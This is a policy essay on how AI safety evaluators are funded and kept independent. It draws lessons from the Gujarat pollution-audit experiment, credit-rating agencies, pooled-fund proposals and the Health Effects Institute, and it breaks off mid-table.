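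### Government budgets

A publicly funded evaluator depends on ministers instead of developers and donors. The UK government set up what is now AISI in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and announced that the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The staff were still as able to test for bias as before, but the government had decided that they should work on other things.

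Ministers can also give an evaluator new work that may conflict with its testing. The UK's AI minister said in 2026 that AISI would help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. If the fund bought a stake in a company whose models AISI later tested, the state would gain financially if the models passed, so a public evaluator can have a commercial conflict of interest even if it charges no fees.

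The American counterpart has been less stable. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. A resignation is not evidence of political pressure, but a developer that shares secrets with such a body needs to believe that it will keep its promises after its leadership changes.

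Rival states will object most to government money, and so may domestic critics who think the government is too close to industry. But a legislature can fund work that has no paying customer, and a state can give its testers classified knowledge and legal powers. The state can also pay others to do the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists government contractors and grants to outside organisations as ways to get tests developed. METR has AISI's support and a small contract with the European AI Office, so a reader who distrusts one government can see that METR doesn't answer to it alone.

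### Sales of other products

An evaluator that also sells other products or services can use the profit to pay for tests, and can afford to lose an evaluation client. But its other customers then have influence over it, which is most awkward when they are AI developers.

Accenture had done business with Anthropic for more than two years before the evaluation agreement. In March 2024 Accenture (2024) announced that it would train more than 1,400 engineers to specialise in Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud service. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its family of models. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to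 Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

Accenture therefore earns money by helping businesses adopt the models that it will now evaluate. If it wrote a damning report, it could lose the evaluation contract and find Claude harder to sell to its own clients. The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests, and that may well be true. Accenture is also big enough to survive losing the evaluation work, which a small laboratory might not be.

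On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions, which Accenture doesn't meet, was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. They would still let a developer pay for an evaluation as long as payment didn't depend on the findings, so they evidently worry more about an evaluator's other business than about the fee.

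Apollo Research, a British evaluator known for testing whether models deceive people, also sells software that monitors AI agents. Demand for monitoring rises when businesses worry about what agents might do, so an evaluator that sells it could be tempted to exaggerate the risks. If AI developers became large customers, the temptation would be to understate them. An evaluator with such a product should disclose how much of its income comes from the product and how much of that comes from companies it tests.

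Epoch sells research and advice to developers and to investment firms such as Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its mission. An investor is a safer customer than a developer because it has no model that needs to pass an evaluation. It may still want to learn of a result before the market does, but an evaluator can avoid giving it that advantage by releasing results to everyone at once.

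### How long the body could last without its largest funder

A funder's threat is only as strong as the evaluator's need for the money. A simple calculation puts a number on that need:

months of survival = reserves ÷ (monthly costs − remaining monthly income)

Suppose an evaluator raises and spends $12 million a year, gets $7.2 million of that from its largest funder, and holds $6 million in reserve. If that funder leaves, the evaluator still spends $1 million a month but takes in only $400,000, and the $600,000 gap uses up the reserve in ten months. If finding a replacement usually takes a year and a half, the evaluator needs $10.8 million in reserve before it can safely offend its main funder.

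The same body does better or worse if other things change when the funder leaves:

| What happens | Monthly gap | Months of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The largest funder leaves | $600,000 | 10 |
| It leaves, and the body at once cuts costs by 30% | $300,000 | 20 |
| It leaves, and so does a donor of $2.4 million a year | $800,000 | 7.5 |
| Both leave, and the reserve has lost a third of its value | $800,000 | 5 |
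| The largest funder leaves, and the body must buy $1.8 million a year of computing it used to get free | $750,000 | 8 |

Donors to AI safety are more likely than most to stop giving at the same time, because several of them made their money in technology and a fall in AI shares could hurt them all at once. Epoch invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would come when its work matters most. But if AI shares fell, its reserve would shrink just as its donors felt poorer. An evaluator worried about such a fall should keep its reserve in low-risk assets.

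The largest funder's share of income can be misleading unless the reserve is reported too. A body that gets 96% of a $12 million budget from one foundation but has $36 million in the bank could operate for more than three years after losing that funding. A body with the same budget that gets 40% from its largest funder and has $800,000 in the bank would last two months after losing that funder.

Redwood Research, the nonprofit that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, may be a real example. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post based on tax filings, its income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about 27 months at that rate with almost no new income. But American charities often record a whole grant in the year it is promised, so a year with hardly any income may simply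 follow a year with a large grant. Some assets may also be tied to particular projects. Whoever runs the test should count only money that the body is free to spend and spread each grant over the years it covers.

The calculation can't measure a developer's control over access. An evaluator with ten years of reserves still can't test an unreleased model if the developer refuses, unless a contract or law requires the developer to allow it.

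## Separating who pays from who picks the evaluator

Reserves help an evaluator survive the loss of a funder, but not win its next contract. When a developer both pays for an evaluation and chooses the evaluator, the choice probably does more harm than the payment. Restaurants pay taxes that fund health inspections, but few people worry about that because a restaurant can't choose its inspector.

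### How lenient evaluators win business

In the earlier example, the rigorous evaluator fails 22% of the models it tests and the lenient one about 11%. Suppose that each starts with 500 of the 1,000 models, that every developer is equally likely to produce a bad model each year, and that a developer whose model fails switches evaluators next time. After one year the rigorous evaluator has 444 models to test. The numbers settle when it has about 330 and the lenient one has about 670, even though neither has taken a bribe or changed its standards. The rigorous evaluator's managers can also see that failing fewer models would win clients back.

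A developer can speed this up by hiring several evaluators and publishing only the best result. Even if the evaluators must be rigorous, using three independent ones instead of one raises a bad model's chance of getting at least one pass from 10% to 27%.

A client who is buying a favourable report has no reason to pay for careful measurement, so fees fall. An evaluator that skips the measurements can charge less, and an honest one has to cut corners or lose the job. A very low price is therefore a warning sign in itself.

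### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that separating who pays from who picks the evaluator can help comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

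The system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to requalify every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for filing false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

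The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old rules. In the reformed system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges, which could not audit these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a repeat check was but not where it would happen.

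In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. Near the end of that year the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare honesty in the two groups.

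The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit. I calculated the figures for the reformed system from the study's estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks | False reports of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports. Auditors under the old rules reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform reduced that bunching but did not end it.

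If auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it, these figures put the false-pass rate, the share of over-limit readings that auditors passed, at roughly 65% under the old rules and 14% after the reform. A reported pass therefore multiplied the odds that a reading was really within the limit by about 1.5 under the old rules and about 7 after the reform. The old system was worse than the lenient evaluator in the earlier example, and the reformed one was fairly close to the rigorous evaluator.

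Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining it.

The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

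The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a plant was slightly over. Making reports about a dangerous AI model more honest would likewise change a developer's conduct only if somebody would act on them.

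### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed system got random assignment, payment from the pool, a higher fee and repeat checks at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began a year later. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so some other change at the start of the second year might explain the jump.

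Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the money without doing the work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. If the fee stayed below the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still skip the measurements. I find this argument convincing, but it isn't an experimental result. The Gujarat results don't support copying only the central pool, which is the easiest part to copy.

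The experiment also didn't test how a permanent system would collect its money or keep its administrators independent. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so no plant had to pay a levy or could withhold one. They also assigned the auditors and had no stake in the verdicts. A permanent fund would have to collect money for many years from the companies it oversees, under administrators whom those companies would try to influence. The researchers warn that the effect might fade, for example if the staff doing repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

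Some of the design would transfer to AI quite easily. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available. The parts of an audit that rely on interviews or judgements about a company's culture would be much harder to recheck, because engineers would have rehearsed their answers by the second interview.

### Credit ratings after borrowers began to pay

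Credit rating agencies grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates to test whether S&P's grades became more generous after it switched.

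"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, and its ratings were higher than S&P's while S&P charged investors. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

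According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality. That pattern is harder to explain without a conflict of interest than the average rise is.

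Higher ratings can still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. On this reading, S&P raised some ratings because it had learned that the borrowers were sounder than they looked.

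The two findings are compatible, since an agency can know more about its clients and also be more lenient with the most profitable ones. An AI evaluator on good terms with a developer may similarly learn more about the developer's systems but report less of what it finds. But the evaluator learns more because it has access, which a law or contract could guarantee without letting the developer choose the evaluator.

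Having someone other than the rated company pay doesn't remove bias either. Investors who own a bond want its rating to stay high, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the paying client's position biased participants' ratings. Scrutiny from more sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but argues that ending issuer payment wouldn't be enough to make ratings accurate. AI evaluators paid by insurers or customers would also have clients who prefer certain results.

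### Reputation and the 2008 crisis

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises a serious argument for issuer payment, which is that a rating agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it. AI developers can make the same argument when they hire a famous accounting firm or a respected laboratory as their evaluator.

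It failed badly in the market for mortgage securities, which are investments backed by bundles of home loans. Moody's and S&P gave many of them AAA, the highest grade. In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading them, and eventually cut the vast majority of those AAA ratings to junk, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report. The agencies had known as early as 2006 that high-risk mortgages were going bad in large numbers but kept issuing good ratings for another six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*.

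Concern for their reputation failed to restrain the rating agencies because accurate ratings would have lost them fees immediately, while the damage from inaccurate ones was years away and might never have come. Issuers paid them nearly $5 billion in fees in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. A research summary in the Review of Finance reports that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security earned them the most. In 2005 complex securities brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more. Simple incompetence would not produce errors that follow revenue.

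The Progressive Policy Institute still defends having issuers pay for ratings, arguing that this gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage securities, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But a rater can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too high. Investors who could hold only very safe assets needed AAA to mean very safe, not just safer than lower-rated securities. AI evaluations that end in a pass or a fail have the same weakness, because ranking five models correctly doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough to release.

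Reputation can give evaluators a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupted market. But reputation works best when customers discover mistakes quickly, and users of AI evaluations seldom can.

After the crisis, the United States still let bond issuers choose the rating agencies they paid. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010 did little to change the system in which issuers pay for their own ratings. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, rank the agencies by accuracy. This is possible for bonds because default rates eventually show how accurate the ratings were, but AI catastrophes are too rare to rank AI safety evaluators the same way.

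### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

A pooled fund collects money from many developers and pays evaluators through an administrator whom the developers do not control. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a compulsory version in more detail. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an evaluator that a public authority has licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might well gain from such a system, but most of the design would restrict evaluators' conduct.

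Under the proposal, an oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator collects the fees and pays for the work. Evaluators bid by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks the bidders' competence, security and staffing before it compares prices. If several bidders qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition. A developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a needed qualification, but can't name a replacement.

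In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator receives its payment in stages as it completes the work, and earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The scheme relies instead on later reviews of each evaluator's work, which would influence its future assignments. The Gujarat bonus, by contrast, rewarded agreement with a second measurement.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

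- Core verification pays for the evaluations themselves.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for responses to incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
- Grants for shared methods and new entrants pay for training, for testing evaluators' skills and for tools that anyone can use.
- Public reporting pays for publishing combined findings from many evaluations.
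- Administration and oversight pays for assigning work, security, appeals and audits of the fund.

The protected reserve matters most for credibility. Without it, people who doubted a finding would have to ask the developer or the original evaluator to pay for a second evaluation. It is also the account most like the repeat checks in Gujarat, although the proposal releases the money for a documented reason and doesn't require a random sample. I would add the random sample, because an evaluator that knows which of its findings are likely to cause disputes can be careful with only those.

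### The American model for compulsory fees

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for collecting the money draws on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that oversees the auditors of public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later amendments require public companies and securities brokers to pay the board an "accounting support fee". The SEC oversees the board's budget and fees, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action.

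The fees fund the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for a government making an industry pay for an independent overseer, but not for a fund assigning an evaluator to each company. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

American drug regulation comes closer. Since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and they can't take an application to a more lenient agency. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a simpler arrangement in which it can order an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and charge the firm. This separates who pays from who picks the reviewer without a pool, and might suit a country with only one or two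 developers.

Recent American AI laws mostly let developers choose their own evaluators. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not require developers to use one. Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, with audits starting in 2028.

### When the largest payer leaves

Suppose five developers share the cost of ten assessments at $2 million each. A 25% reserve raises the total from $20 million to $25 million. The last column shows what the other four would owe if the largest developer left a voluntary fund and they tried to keep it at full size.

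| Developer | Share | Levy | Levy after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $10 million | nothing |
| B | 30% | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |
| C | 15% | $3.75 million | $6.25 million |
| D | 10% | $2.5 million | $4.17 million |
| E | 5% | $1.25 million | $2.08 million |

Each remaining developer would have to pay two thirds more, partly to test a competitor that no longer contributes. B would then be covering half the budget and might leave next.

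The others could instead let the fund shrink. With $15 million, it can pay for six assessments and keep its 25% reserve. If four of the original ten assessments were of A's models, the fund can still pay for the rest, and everyone still in it gets the same service as before. But the public loses the evaluations of the largest developer, which may be the ones it most needs. The fund's finances could look healthy despite this loss, so a voluntary fund should publish which developers it does not cover.

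The threat of leaving could be enough to win A a more lenient evaluator or a narrower set of tests. A compulsory fund removes most of that power, since A would still owe $10 million if it left. But the fund could still run short of cash. If A refuses to pay and goes to court, the fund has $15 million coming in and $20 million of assessments to buy. A $5 million reserve saved the previous year would cover the shortfall for exactly one year. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require payment in advance and to specify what happens to the fund if a company becomes insolvent.

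Developers that won't accept a compulsory levy could pay several years in advance. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, is funded through an irrevocable trust. Meta initially put in $130 million to cover about six years. It can't take that money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board still depends on Meta for further payments. If A had paid three years of its levy into such a trust, the fund would have three years to replace A's contributions.

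How the levy is calculated also affects developers' behaviour. Charging a share of capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, makes the fund grow with the industry. Kalkar and colleagues would base the fee on the expected work, taking into account how many model families a developer has and how often it changes them. That is fairer to a company with few products, but it gives developers a reason to describe a major change as a minor one.

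### Sending the wrong evaluator

Random assignment suited Gujarat because the auditors all held the same certificate and measured the same pollutants. AI evaluators are more specialised. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research concentrates on deception and that another nonprofit, SecureBio, assesses biological risks. It would make no sense to choose between them at random to test whether a model could help make a pathogen.

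A lottery can pick an evaluator that isn't qualified for the task, but an administrator can avoid this by drawing only from those that are. Kalkar and colleagues would designate each evaluator for defined kinds of work and let specialists form teams, with one organisation accountable for the result. They also leave more to the committee's judgement than a lottery would, which should match evaluators to tasks better but gives developers someone to lobby.

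A developer's right to object needs limits too. If four evaluators qualify and the developer can reject three by alleging conflicts of interest, it has chosen the fourth. Someone other than the developer should rule on each objection, and the fund should publish how many objections each developer makes.

An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. For complex settings such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period so that they don't become dependent on one company. A non-renewable assignment of, say, three years would partly serve both aims.

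### A small pool of evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised evaluation bodies probably had only a few hundred people working full time on frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50, while AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. By comparison, 42 audit firms worked on the 473 plants in the first year of the Gujarat experiment.

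When only one body can do a particular test, choosing the evaluator at random has no effect. Paying it through a fund still helps, because the developer can't threaten to withhold the fee, but the evaluator can set its own price and the fund can't easily replace it if its work is poor. Having so few evaluators also makes it harder for a developer to shop around for a favorable verdict, provided the law stops it from using an unqualified one.

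Better pay would probably attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, where the central pool paid nearly twice the usual price, more auditors wanted to take part than the researchers could use. But Gujarat already had certified auditors, while the skills needed to test a frontier model take years to acquire and developers pay very well for them. The grants for new entrants would therefore need to start well before the fund began assigning work. While evaluators remain scarce, an administrator could assign them randomly only in fields with at least three or four qualified bodies, and openly describe assignments in other fields as appointments.

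More evaluators won't necessarily bring different views. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Choosing one at random from ten like-minded evaluators would not solve that problem.

### Capture of the administrator

A pooled fund also lets developers focus their influence on the one administrator that assigns and pays all the evaluators, rather than on each evaluator separately. An administrator under their influence could weaken evaluations even without favouring weak evaluators, by setting fees too low for thorough work or approving only narrow plans.

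Kalkar and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers and evaluators could give technical advice but would not help govern the fund. Committee members would disclose conflicts of interest and stand aside where they had one. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget, and an outside auditor would check the accounts every year. Public money could also supplement the levy, much as government and carmakers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which researches air pollution.

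The design's remaining weakness is that the administrator, though supposed to be independently governed, would sit within the oversight body that licenses evaluators and reviews their work. Anyone who captured the oversight body could remove an inconvenient evaluator from the list before the administrator could assign it. Making the administrator and the oversight body separate organisations, with separately appointed boards, would cost more but make it harder to capture both.

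Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular payment model because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work. A new fund could start to provide that evidence by publishing each assignment, the list of qualified evaluators considered and the price. If the fund assigned evaluators by lottery, outsiders could use simple arithmetic to check whether a developer got the same lenient evaluator more often than chance would predict. The check would be less conclusive if a committee chose the evaluators, because the committee could always reply that it had picked the best candidate.

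## Sharing the cost between opposed parties: the Health Effects Institute

When AI developers jointly fund an evaluator, they all want their own systems to pass. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, has funders who want different things. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution from vehicles, and the other funders, companies that make cars, trucks and engines, have to meet those limits.

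In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies would save money if the tests found little harm, and EPA would find its rules easier to defend if they found a lot, so each side had a reason to dismiss the other's results. Daniel Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls what followed "dueling, defensive science". He was HEI's president, so this is the institute's own account, but it is plausible because EPA would have had reason to doubt a carmaker's results even if the best toxicologists in the country had produced them.

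The head of EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative in 1978 and 1979, and HEI opened in 1980. By 1986, EPA was sharing the cost with 24 manufacturers, and each federal dollar paid for two dollars of research, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### How HEI limits its funders' control

EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both accept each member of HEI's board, so either side can keep out anyone it considers hostile. This favours people whose reputations neither side can easily attack. The first chair, who served until 2001, was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had ordered fired during the Watergate scandal. The Health Effects Institute's annual report (2025) lists eleven directors. None holds a post at EPA or a vehicle maker, although one chairs the board of a motoring association.

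The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the funders. The research committee runs open competitions for studies, picks the winners and supervises the work. The review committee examines each final report and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the report. Because the committees are separate, nobody judges a study they chose and supervised.

Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a report of every analysis they ran. HEI publishes negative results as well as positive ones. If a team tried ten analyses and only one found an effect, a journal article might describe just that one, while the HEI report would include all ten.

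HEI's funders help choose its research questions. HEI writes a research plan every five years after consulting EPA, the industry and others, and its funding comes up for renewal at the same time. But according to Greenbaum, the funders take no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. HEI refuses to recommend policies because its board fears that people would read any later finding as a defence of the earlier recommendation.

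### The fight over the Harvard data

HEI's best-known project was a reanalysis of two studies by other researchers. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society (ACS) followed 552,138 adults and found a 17% difference across 50 cities. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across.

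In 1997 EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles, and members of Congress and industry demanded the raw data. When Douglas Dockery, who ran the Six Cities study, went to Washington to testify that year, he met protesters in white lab coats who carried signs demanding that Harvard release the data. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*, they worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group.

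There was a case for releasing the data, since taxpayers had helped pay for the research and an expensive rule depended partly on numbers that outsiders could not check. There was also a case for withholding them, because Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality and the people asking for their health records included industry lawyers, as the trade publication Truckinginfo reported. In April 1997 Harvard offered HEI the data and asked it for an independent reanalysis. ACS later made the same request.

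According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board appointed a nine-member expert panel to oversee the project. The board excluded anyone affiliated with the two studies but did not automatically reject scientists who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two panel members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. A separate advisory board, which could comment but not decide, included people from Mobil, EPA and the United Auto Workers union.

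Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel checked the best-qualified ones for three kinds of conflict of interest: research meant to advance a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of EPA's own review of the evidence. It chose a group of Canadian university researchers led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed a memorandum on access. Krewski's team could use the original data but needed the original researchers' written consent to share them. HEI agreed to set up a secure computing facility, and to return or dispose of all copies at the end. The original researchers kept ownership of their data, answered the team's questions and could publish comments with the results, but took no part in the reanalysis.

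### What the reanalysis found

An audit team checked a sample of the original records while Krewski's team tried to reproduce the published results. The table gives the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, so 1.26 means a 26% higher rate.

| Study | Original result | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

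The auditors found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded or included subjects, but correcting them did not materially change the results. They could not audit the air quality data in the ACS study, so Krewski's team built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

Reproducing a number is a weak test, because a faulty method applied twice to the same data gives the same wrong answer. The team also tried other methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out. Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status made little difference to the results.

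Other changes to the analysis mattered more. In the ACS data, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for changes in a city's population, similarities between neighbouring cities, or sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant when the team accounted for the general fall in particle levels during the study. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths.

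The original finding held up, but EPA's critics had new grounds to question whether fine particles caused all of the harm. An organization trying to please either funder would have had reason to leave out part of these results.

### How the critics responded

Truckinginfo reported that the new work had validated the Harvard research, unwelcome news for an industry that runs on diesel. A column published by Fox News attacked the underlying data instead. ACS had sent 70,000 volunteers to question friends, relatives and neighbours, and nobody had checked the answers. The column also called it incredible that people who did heavy exercise appeared to die at the same rate as people who did none.

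This objection has some merit. An auditor can find an answer that somebody copied wrongly, but not one that was untrue when the participant gave it. If the answers about exercise were unreliable, adjusting for them could not fully rule out exercise as an explanation. But exercise would explain the result only if people in dirtier cities also did less of it, and the column's complaint about data quality gives no evidence that they did.

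The American Trucking Association led a legal challenge to the limits, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in February 2001, according to DieselNet's *EPA ozone and PM2.5 standards upheld by the US Supreme Court* (2001). The industry had argued that EPA acted unconstitutionally and should have considered costs, so the Court did not rule on the science.

In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed EPA for the data from the same two studies. Its chairman, Lamar Smith, was still complaining that the agency relied on "secret data", according to AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists. HEI had given a good answer to anyone who wanted to know whether the published numbers were right, but it had less to offer opponents who wanted the data or wanted to get rid of the rule.

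### Speed, caution and the choice of questions

HEI is slow. Six years after it opened, it had completed 4 of its 49 projects, although GAO expected reports on another 28 by late 1986. The reanalysis appeared three years after EPA had adopted the limits. HEI replied that it had timed the work for EPA's next review, which would influence the standards due in 2002.

That was reasonable for a limit that would last for years. But developers may replace a frontier model within months, so an AI body built like HEI would be better suited to questions that outlast any one model, such as whether a popular test misses dangerous capabilities. Another evaluator would still have to test each new release.

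HEI's refusal to recommend policies is also inconvenient for people who want to know what to do about a finding. Greenbaum accepts that HEI has failed if its work does not support better decisions, but leaves the decisions to others. An AI evaluator could compromise by stating whether a model meets a threshold that a public authority has set, without saying whether the threshold is right.

The objection about industry influence is harder to answer because the sponsors do affect the agenda. HEI's charter, quoted in Watson's *Project History and Organization*, gave it the job of studying "the health effects of emissions from motor vehicles". HEI has since added work on oil and gas and on pollution abroad, but its funders still help to set priorities. Because HEI consults both sides, neither can keep an awkward question off the agenda by itself, but a question that both would prefer to avoid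 could still be left out.

EPA has also complained about HEI's agenda. It told GAO that at least 44% of HEI's research was highly relevant to current regulation, so up to 56% may not have been. GAO recommended more open discussion between EPA and HEI, which would make the research more useful to EPA but also give a funder more influence.

The best evidence against capture is that HEI publishes results its funders may dislike. In February 2025 it released a study that supported regulating carmakers, which had helped to fund the institute. The study, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Local measures to reduce traffic congestion seemed to have had little effect.

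In 1986 officials from both EPA and the industry told GAO that HEI's work was credible and objective. Both funded HEI, but their agreement is still some evidence of its credibility because they disagreed about so much else. The public may be harder to convince, since experiments suggest that people can distrust a partnership that includes a company even when its other members are neutral.

### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

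HEI's accounts show that the balance between its funders has shifted. The figures are for years ending in June, in millions of dollars.

| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
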